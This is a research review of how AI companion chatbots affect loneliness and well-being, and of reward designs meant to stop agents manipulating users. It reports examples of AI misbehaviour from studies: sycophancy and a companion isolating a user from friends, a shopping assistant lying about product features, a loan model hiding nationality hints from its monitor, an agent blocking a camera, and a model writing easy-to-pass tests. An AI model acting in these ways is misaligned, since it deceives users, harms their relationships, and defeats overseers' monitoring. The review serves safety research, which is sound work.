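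*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

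None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, although the conversations differed. This fits the health results from Kirk and colleagues, but it is less conclusive because the groups were smaller, with only about 330 people per mode. Groups of that size were probably too small to detect an effect as small as the 0.06 standard deviations they found for emotional topics.

The better-known finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Although the trial was randomised, this is only a correlation, because Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but feeling lonely may also lead people to use the chatbot more. Cause and effect are equally unclear in their finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, were more dependent on it.

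The correlation still matters for reward design because an engagement reward gives the most credit for the users who talk most, and in this trial those users were doing worst. A developer who read their heavy use as a sign of success would be mistaken, even if the chatbot did not cause their problems.

### Character.AI users over a year

Neither trial focused on people who had chosen a companion app for themselves. A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented or fictional characters, and 244 of them also donated their chat transcripts. A developer who asked these users why they used the app would miss most of the companionship. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason, but slightly over half described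 the chatbot with a word such as "friend" or "partner", and more than 80% of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support.

Heavier use at first appeared to be associated with higher well-being, but the result changed when the researchers looked at who was using the app and why. Intense users who were proud of their use or found it meaningful tended to do well. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they had started using the app for companionship. Willingness to share sensitive information was also associated with lower well-being, although in human relationships it is usually associated with better well-being.

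The headline's "may worsen" is too strong for this design. The survey measured everything at about the same time, so it cannot separate the app's effect on isolated people from their reasons for seeking it out. People willing to share their transcripts may also differ from other users.

To address the question of timing, members of the same team later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Heavy users at the start were more likely to still be using chatbots a year later, and used them more for companionship. Engagement at the start did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. But people who were still highly engaged at the second survey had slightly lower well-being.

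Zhang and colleagues' estimates do not really support their conclusion that spending less time with other people in person mainly explains this link. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being, so this route accounts for roughly 0.17 × 0.14, or 0.02 standard deviations, of lower well-being. The remaining direct association was −0.06, which was not statistically significant but was about three times as large.

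The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. Someone who became depressed in the spring might have withdrawn from friends and turned to the app because of the depression, which would produce the same pattern. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use may in turn make them lonelier.

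### Advice about personal conflicts

An agent's advice can also affect a user's relationships with other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to sycophantic advice about conflicts with others. People who received it became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and trusted the chatbot more.

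Proxy and target separate particularly clearly here because the same conversation raised the proxy and lowered the target. Suppose someone forgot a friend's birthday and asks an agent whether the friend is overreacting. If the agent says yes, the user gives it a good rating, but that rating doesn't reflect the effect on the friend, who might otherwise have received an apology.

Being less willing to make up is not always harmful, because some people apologise too readily and some relationships are better left broken. People also don't always act on their intentions, and someone who feels vindicated in the evening may still ring the friend the next morning. But a user's rating cannot show whether an agent helps people stand up for themselves or takes their side whatever they have done.

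Warmth and sycophancy may also be difficult to separate in training, so a developer who rewards warmth may get sycophancy without rewarding it directly. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model on sycophancy benchmarks, its average score rose from 36.9% at a steering dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Participants received less extreme doses, but the score rose steadily with the dose.

### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

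Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews them, including experiments by De Freitas's own group. In those, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

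The relief recurred during a week of daily use but did not accumulate. If someone's loneliness is 60 out of 100 before each evening's conversation and 50 after it, the person still starts the eighth evening at 60. An agent rewarded for the change during each conversation would nevertheless receive the full reward every time. The relief has some value, as a painkiller does for a recurring headache, but it would be a poor reason to give up an evening with friends.

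De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion had better emotional and general well-being than students without the app. They also felt more connected to their university, so the companion did not seem to be replacing campus life. The study is some of the best evidence in favour of companions because it lasted longer than a week and covered life outside the app. But a wellness product may be designed for quite different purposes from an app that sells romance.

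He thinks attachment itself can be healthy. A person may turn to a companion for comfort and then feel secure enough to deal with the rest of life, as children do with a reliable parent. He admits that the weakest part of the case is the evidence that people go on to feel this secure. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, which could be a reason for either hope or concern.

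De Freitas thinks the danger lies in features that make users feel responsible for the agent. People have separate motives for seeking care and for giving it, and a companion that acts hurt when someone logs off appeals to the motives for giving it. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. He predicts that feelings of responsibility and guilt will help explain why some users withdraw from other people. Nobody has tested this yet. The separation-distress question in the trials by Kirk and colleagues could not test it, since someone might feel sad that the conversations are over because they will miss the agent or because they imagine that it will miss them.

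### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared the agents with.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness experiments by De Freitas's group | Up to a week | Solitary activities, or a human stranger | More relief than the solitary activities, about the same as the stranger |
| Wellness companion for students | Six weeks | No app | Better well-being |
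| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | A colder version of the agent | No difference in health |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other voices and topics | No significant differences |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 months | Less engaged users | Slightly lower well-being |

The benefits appear when people who use the agent are compared with people who are alone or have no app. They disappear when two versions of the agent are compared, since the versions may both provide whatever benefit there is. De Freitas similarly criticizes the strongest studies suggesting that companions replace human contact, because they lack a comparison group without AI. This criticism is fair and applies to the trial by Fang and colleagues, which for the same reason also cannot show that chatbots are useless.

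*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding comparison. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a short journal entry. Sam did not provide the same psychological benefits as the fellow student, even though the researchers had designed it around principles from relationship science. De Freitas points out that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The face-to-face meeting may be part of the explanation and not a flaw in the study, since another new student can become a friend, introduce other friends or save a seat at lunch.

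Both results can be true, because an AI companion may help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone and still be worse than talking to a person who was available. Whether it benefits a particular user depends on what it replaces, which ratings and chat logs don't record.

The choice of outcome also matters. The clearest benefits are in loneliness and mood right after a conversation, whereas the studies with null or negative results mostly used questions about life in general. The effect of study length is harder to judge, because the longest studies are also the ones without random assignment. The association found in the 12-month studies might have been present on the first day, so the table does not establish that companions help for a week, do nothing for a month and cause harm over a year.

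The participants differ as well, and an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose a companion improves well-being by 0.1 standard deviations for 90% of users, who have friends and use it occasionally, and reduces it by 0.9 for the other 10%, who have nobody else. The average effect is zero, so a trial of ordinary adults would find no effect, while a survey of isolated heavy users would find them doing badly. The Character.AI results make a difference of this kind plausible, though not necessarily one of this size. A trial would have to recruit many isolated people to detect it, and researchers have the most reason to hesitate before assigning those people to a companion for a year.

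## Reward designs meant to remove the incentive to manipulate

Ratings, attachment and repeat visits were poor guides to well-being even in trials where no agent had been trained on them. Researchers have proposed several ways to train an agent without rewarding it for manipulating people. Some change which effects of a reply count towards the reward, or how far into the future they count. Others judge replies later, optimise the reward less strongly or remove relationship measures from training. Most of the tests used small simulations, programming tasks or shopping, so predictions about how well these designs would work for a companion rest partly on argument.

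### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) address the difficulty of writing a reward for someone's beliefs or preferences. They call part of a situation *delicate* if designers cannot easily specify what would be good for it and an agent trying to change it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They remove any reward the agent would earn by changing those beliefs, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

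In simplified notation, with Z for the delicate part of the situation, the two kinds of training score an action a as follows:

ordinary score = reward(a, Z as it develops after a)

path-specific score = reward(a, Z as it would have developed after a default action)

The agent still gets credit for all its other effects. In the earlier isolation example, training could treat the user's standards as delicate and hold them at their starting point. Isolation would then always score below support, so the agent would gain nothing by isolating the user.

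In a small test of such an agent, it has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. A companion trained this way would not try to make its user lonely, but it would adapt to a user who became lonely for other reasons, and could still learn to do whatever earns high ratings from lonely people.

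The designer has to estimate how the person would have developed under the default. The most principled way is to simulate the person's development under a policy the designer trusts. Cruder ways are to assume that the person changes at a typical rate or not at all. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in users' preferences with little effect on accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time.

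None of them stopped the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method removes the incentive to influence people but not the influence itself, so it is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may hold for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures. It seems less likely to hold for an isolated user's opinion of their friends, since the user may discuss those friends only with the companion.

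The method also requires a causal diagram of the user, some way to observe their beliefs, and a simulation, because experiments alone cannot generally identify these effects over more than one step. Choosing what counts as delicate is a moral decision. If the designer lists the user's opinion of their friends but not the user's mood, the agent can still earn reward by making the user anxious and then soothing them.

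### Penalties for changing preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising a system for causing unusual changes in a person, whether the changes are a means to higher reward or a side effect. A path-specific objective does not address side effects.

1. They train a model on past interactions to infer users' preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them.
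2. They simulate the new recommender with this model before anyone releases it.
3. They also judge its recommendations by the preferences users had at the start, and by those they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random.

The random recommender stands in for having no recommender. Training then maximises the sum of three values, which rate the recommendations by users' current preferences, their initial preferences and these "natural" preferences. The table shows results for simulated users.

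| Recommendations judged by | Ordinary long-horizon training | Training with the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement in the first row falls by about 30%. The gains in the other rows are unsurprising, because the penalised recommender was trained on all three values. Plots of users' preferences are better evidence. They show that the preferences stayed closer to their natural course instead of converging on one spot.

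These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which a developer could not safely do with real people. When they trained on the learned model instead, the penalties worked about as well. But the model overestimated the ordinary recommender's total as 7.17, when it was actually 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a developer could use it to choose between them but not to decide whether either was safe enough to release.

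A companion would need a different baseline. Random recommendations roughly approximate an unfiltered feed, but receiving random replies from a companion would not resemble life without one. People on a waiting list would be a better comparison. Even with a good baseline, the method can penalise beneficial changes. Someone sinking into depression might naturally lose interest in their friends, and an agent that revived that interest would be penalised for departing from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless systems.

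### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, leave the person out of the calculation and restrict how the agent learns to plan. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each step earns

reward = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

and training ignores everything that happens after the step. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

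Suppose a companion agent tells its user, "Your friends take you for granted." Ordinary long-horizon training credits this remark with the high ratings the user gives months later, once they rely on the agent. MONA bases the remark's reward only on the immediate rating and the overseer's forecast. The overseer can give it a low forecast because it doesn't look helpful, even without recognising a plan to isolate the user.

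Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on hidden tests.
- In a loan task, a model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality improved the decisions. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor missed it. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
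- In a grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in a second box. The MONA agent did not.

These tasks are artificial, and the language-model ones last only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to start as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

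MONA limits performance because it keeps an agent from learning any strategy that nobody understands, whether harmful or good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A companion trained with MONA might miss an odd but effective way to help people make friends. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

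MONA does nothing about single-step reward hacking, and the MONA paper gives sycophancy as an example. If a flattering reply wins approval immediately, training will reinforce it. The paper proves that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

This is why the method fails when the overseer has grown fond of the agent. Suppose the overseer is the user, who would once have scored the remark about friends at −1. Six months later they trust the agent and add two points to everything it says, so the remark scores +1 and training reinforces it. The agent had no incentive to spend those months earning the user's trust, but ordinary warmth may have earned it anyway. The user's approval then no longer filters out harmful steps. An overseer who never talks to the agent and reads messages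 from many users in random order would be harder to charm, though a warm, confident message can impress a stranger too.

The approval also must not depend on what actually happens. In another version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of a fixed model's decision. The agent learned to put hints in its summaries that influenced the fixed model, and nationality affected decisions again. A company could cause a similar problem by releasing the version that keeps the most users, even if it trained every version with MONA.

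### Judging after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the incentive to manipulate to ratings that depend on forecasts. An evaluator who rates advice right after getting it has to predict how it will turn out, so the agent can raise the rating by making them too optimistic. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

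They trained shopping assistants on this kind of feedback. A simulated customer wanted a product with a certain feature, asked the assistant about three options and decided whether to buy one. In ordinary training, the customer rated the conversation right after deciding, while in hindsight training the customer first learned whether the product had the feature. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

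The researchers then tested the assistants with 200 people, half using each version. Ratings run from 1 to 5. The value of a decision is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
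| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who relied on the first row would have seen no important difference. Immediate ratings also correlated with the value of the decision among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not among those who used the other assistant. Goodhart's law would predict this, since only the other assistant had been trained to optimise those ratings.

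The result is less directly useful for a companion. Liang and colleagues could tell participants whether a television had 8K resolution, which is a matter of fact. Their theory relies on the simulated state of the world being independent of what the agent told the user. But in a relationship, the user's own state is an important part of the outcome, and the conversation helps produce it. The theory also assumes that the user's preferences are fixed, so it does not cover an agent that changes the standards the user later rates by.

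Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback because an agent rewarded for outcomes can learn strategies that nobody understands. Liang and colleagues want to free evaluators from making predictions, whereas MONA depends on those predictions. Which design is better depends on whether the agent can more easily influence the forecast or the outcome measure. The outcome measure is clearly harder to distort than the forecast when it concerns a product specification, but it may be easier to distort when it concerns a user's feelings about the agent.

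### Delayed surveys and well-being outcomes

A developer could wait for real outcomes instead of simulating them, for example by surveying users six months later. The main practical difficulty is noise, because illness, work and other people also affect well-being. If one version of a companion improves well-being by 0.1 standard deviations more than another, the developer needs about 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, so one person's survey would provide almost no evidence about which version was better.

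It would be even less informative about individual messages. If someone exchanged 3,000 messages with the agent in those six months, a single number has to guide training on all of them. The simplest method gives them equal credit, so a message that encouraged a call to a sister gets the same credit as one that discouraged it. With enough users, these errors in credit would average out. The developer could speed this up by using a language model to judge which messages mattered, as *Sotopia-RL* does for single conversations, but the agent would then be training on that model's guesses. The company may also have replaced that version of the agent by the time the answers arrive.

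The delay also gives the agent six months to influence the answers. It could keep telling users how much happier they seem, or encourage them to credit the agent with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Questions about events, such as how often the user saw friends, are harder to influence than questions about feelings, but an agent rewarded for more frequent visits could push users into brief, grudging ones. The survey also needs to include people who stopped using the app, because otherwise driving unhappy users away would raise the average.

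### Staying close to a trusted policy

Some remedies keep an imperfect reward and limit how far training pursues it. *Correlated Proxies* offers a theory of how much restraint is needed. It starts from a base policy whose behaviour the designer accepts and maximises

proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where χ² measures the difference between the situations and actions that the trained policy encounters and those the base policy encounters. The theory suggests setting λ = σ × √(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. With a correlation of 0.6, λ is 0.8σ. With 0.95, it is only about 0.3σ, because a better proxy needs less restraint.

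The usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback compares the trained policy's choices with the base policy's in each situation, not the situations those choices lead to. This makes no difference for single replies, but small changes can add up over a long horizon. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A companion could similarly change each reply only slightly and still leave its user in quite a different situation after a year.

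The table compares true rewards in three simulations. Higher values, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| Training | Diabetes | Pandemic control | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy without restraint | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| χ² penalty on individual choices | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |

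Both penalties prevented the worst results, but only the penalty that included situations beat the base policy in all three. The table shows each method at its best setting, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A companion's developer does not know the true reward and would also have to estimate r.

The penalty also relies on the base policy being acceptable. If the original model already flatters people, staying close to it preserves the flattery. The penalty is also limited to comparing situations that the developer can observe. A chat log might look normal while the user's friendships are disappearing, so a penalty calculated from the log could miss a change more important than any the log shows.

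### Several proxies and a ceiling on closeness

Using several reward models makes it harder for an agent to exploit the faults of any one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes Constrained PPO, a 2023 method that stops training from pushing each reward model's score past the point where it is useful. A companion might be scored on helpfulness, honesty and closeness, each with its own limit. Ratings of trust, intimacy and appreciation would give much less protection, because all three mostly reflect the user's general feeling about the agent.

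A simple design caps the reward for closeness. Suppose closeness runs from 0 to 10 and the agent earns nothing extra above 7. If supportive behaviour already brings a user to 7, isolating them to reach 9 earns no more reward. But if supportive behaviour brings a reserved user only to 5, manipulating them to reach 7 still earns 2 more points. Using the same cap for everyone therefore gives the least protection to people who prefer to keep their distance.

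Some evidence from ordinary language-model training suggests that reward ceilings help. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower maximum reward substantially reduced reward hacking, and that rewards worked best when they rose quickly at first and then levelled off gradually. This reward shape should also suit a companion, since being pleasant to talk to matters more than being the most important presence in someone's life.

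A ceiling on reward limits what an agent can earn from a shortcut, but it does not ensure that the agent learns something better. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a reward for relieving needs, similar to the relief of eating when hungry. The agent loses reward when its needs grow and gains it when they shrink, so it can never collect more than 0.75 points in total from this source. Metoyer then added an action that immediately reset all the needs.

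The main task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents learned it in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in only 2 of 80 with it. The best strategy for earning reward was to use the reset once or twice and still complete the task, but the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 points for each reset restored learning in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 did not.

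The experiment shows that a limited reward for a shortcut can stop an agent from learning a more valuable task, although a grid world with a reset button is very different from a conversation. Similarly, a companion that could relieve loneliness with a comforting phrase, as in the loneliness simulation by Adorno and colleagues, might never learn the harder skill of helping the user repair a friendship. A small penalty for repeated comfort might help, but the developer would need to know when comfort had become a shortcut.

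### Keeping relationship measures for audits

The simplest way to stop an agent from gaming a closeness score is not to train on it. The reward can cover accurate information and whether the agent did what the user asked, while relationship measures are used only to evaluate the trained agent. The agent then has no direct incentive to raise those measures, although training may still reward manipulation if it improves a score the reward does include.

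*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, can be used before release to measure whether a chatbot reinforces parasocial behaviour, meaning a one-sided attachment to the chatbot. Its simulated users withdraw from human contact, become almost totally dependent and treat the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their lives. The cases are deliberately extreme so that people who disagree about AI companions can still agree that a chatbot should not encourage such behaviour. A chatbot could therefore score well and still cause milder harm, such as leading a user to call a friend once a month instead of every week.

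After release, reports from friends or family could reveal things the user has stopped noticing. A sister can say whether her brother still returns her calls, even if he is content not to. In couples, a partner's answers added almost nothing to predictions of how satisfied someone was, but these reports would be used to track how the user treats other people, not to predict satisfaction. They need the user's consent, and some relatives will blame the app for a distance they caused themselves. The most isolated users may have nobody who could give a report.

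Randomised withdrawal tests the agent's effect more directly. A developer could ask for volunteers, pause the agent for a random half of them for a month, and compare the groups' sleep, mood and contact with other people. If the people without the agent see their friends more often, the agent was probably taking up time they would have spent with friends. Results from the first few days may mostly reflect the shock of losing the agent, so the later weeks matter more. The trial measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started.

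People in a crisis should not take part, because withdrawal could harm them. Turning off only notifications, memory or emotional appeals for a random group would be gentler and would help identify which feature causes a problem, but it would not show whether people are better off with the companion than without it.

Developers also need to recruit enough vulnerable users to measure how the agent affects them. Suppose 2% of users are highly isolated and the agent lowers their well-being by half a standard deviation. A trial needs about 63 isolated people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. A random sample would need about 6,300 users in total to include that many, and even then average well-being across all users would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Recruiting isolated people directly is much more efficient, if the developer can identify them without intruding on their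 privacy.

An audit stops being separate from training if the company uses it repeatedly to choose between versions. Choosing the best of fifty agents by their score on one benchmark is a mild form of optimisation. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by using questions the company has not seen and reporting only whether the agent passed.

### What developers disclose and what the law restricts

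Companies reveal only part of what they optimise. OpenAI and Meta have described some of the ways they use feedback from users. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a design for a companion system, treats optimising for engagement alone as a threat and includes controls against dependency and exclusivity. These accounts describe training choices or intentions, so outsiders would still need evidence about users and would need to know which metrics companies use to decide whether to release a version.

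Laws in force in 2026 mostly regulate what users see, not how companies train their agents. California's *SB 243* requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). New York's earlier law requires crisis referrals and reminders every three hours that the user is talking to an AI system, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect*.

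The California Assembly's *SB 243* analysis describes a draft that required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". That clause would have come close to regulating engagement rewards. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) says the law that passed lacks the stronger limits on manipulative engagement found in Washington and Oregon.

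China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. Article 19 requires a convenient way for users to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services*. This is relevant to apps that plead with users who say goodbye, but it doesn't by itself prevent companies from training on engagement. Providers must also submit safety assessments before launch and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

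The strictest American rules protect children, and several have not yet taken effect. Washington's law requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, turns off notifications for children by default and limits use to two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. It also turns off lasting memory by default, with some exceptions for children 16 and older.

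New York's new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits chatbots from flattering minors, encouraging their isolation or pursuing engagement in ways that override safety measures, among other behaviour (Legal 500, *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors*, 2026). A chatbot also may not use personal information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier. This makes it harder for an agent to learn a child's weaknesses, but it also prevents the agent from asking a day later about bullying the child described. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement (*New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026).

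### One companion under each design

Suppose a companion agent talks every evening with a recently divorced man who has a sister and two close friends. Three kinds of behaviour would raise its ratings. It can tell him the divorce was entirely his wife's fault, which pleases him immediately. It can criticise his sister, which annoys him for a few weeks and then makes him rely on the agent. Or it can comfort him so dependably that he calls his friends less, even though it never discourages him from calling.

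| Design | Blaming his wife | Criticising his sister | Comfort that replaces calls to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Still pays unless his view of the divorce counts as delicate | Stops paying if the model of him is accurate | Can continue as a side effect |
| Preference-shift penalty | Still pays if it changes him very little | Costs reward | Costs reward, but so might helping him enjoy new company |
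| Approval of each step | Pays if it impresses the overseer | Gets no credit for his later reliance | Continues if every message looks kind |
| Later judgement | Pays less if he comes to regret believing it | Still pays if he comes to agree | Pays less if the survey asks about friends |
| Trusted base policy and ceiling | Continues if the base policy does it | Limited, but may still pay below the ceiling | Limited if the developer can observe it |
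| Audits outside training | A benchmark may catch it before release | His sister may report it | A withdrawal trial may reveal it |

Combining designs would help because they fail in different cases. An overseer who never talks to the agent could reject criticism of the sister, while an audit could discover that kind messages were replacing calls to friends. But MONA requires approval that does not depend on outcomes, so the developer could not simply add the audit results to the reward. Instead, the overseers could read the results to improve their forecasts. The outcomes would then influence training only through reasons that a person had understood and accepted.

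All of these designs work less well if the man has no sister or friends when he starts using the companion. A baseline that freezes his current preferences may preserve his reliance on the companion, no relative can report a change in him, and withdrawing the companion might leave him with nobody to talk to. The developer would have to decide whether the companion should encourage him to meet people, even if he gives lower ratings to the conversations in which it does.
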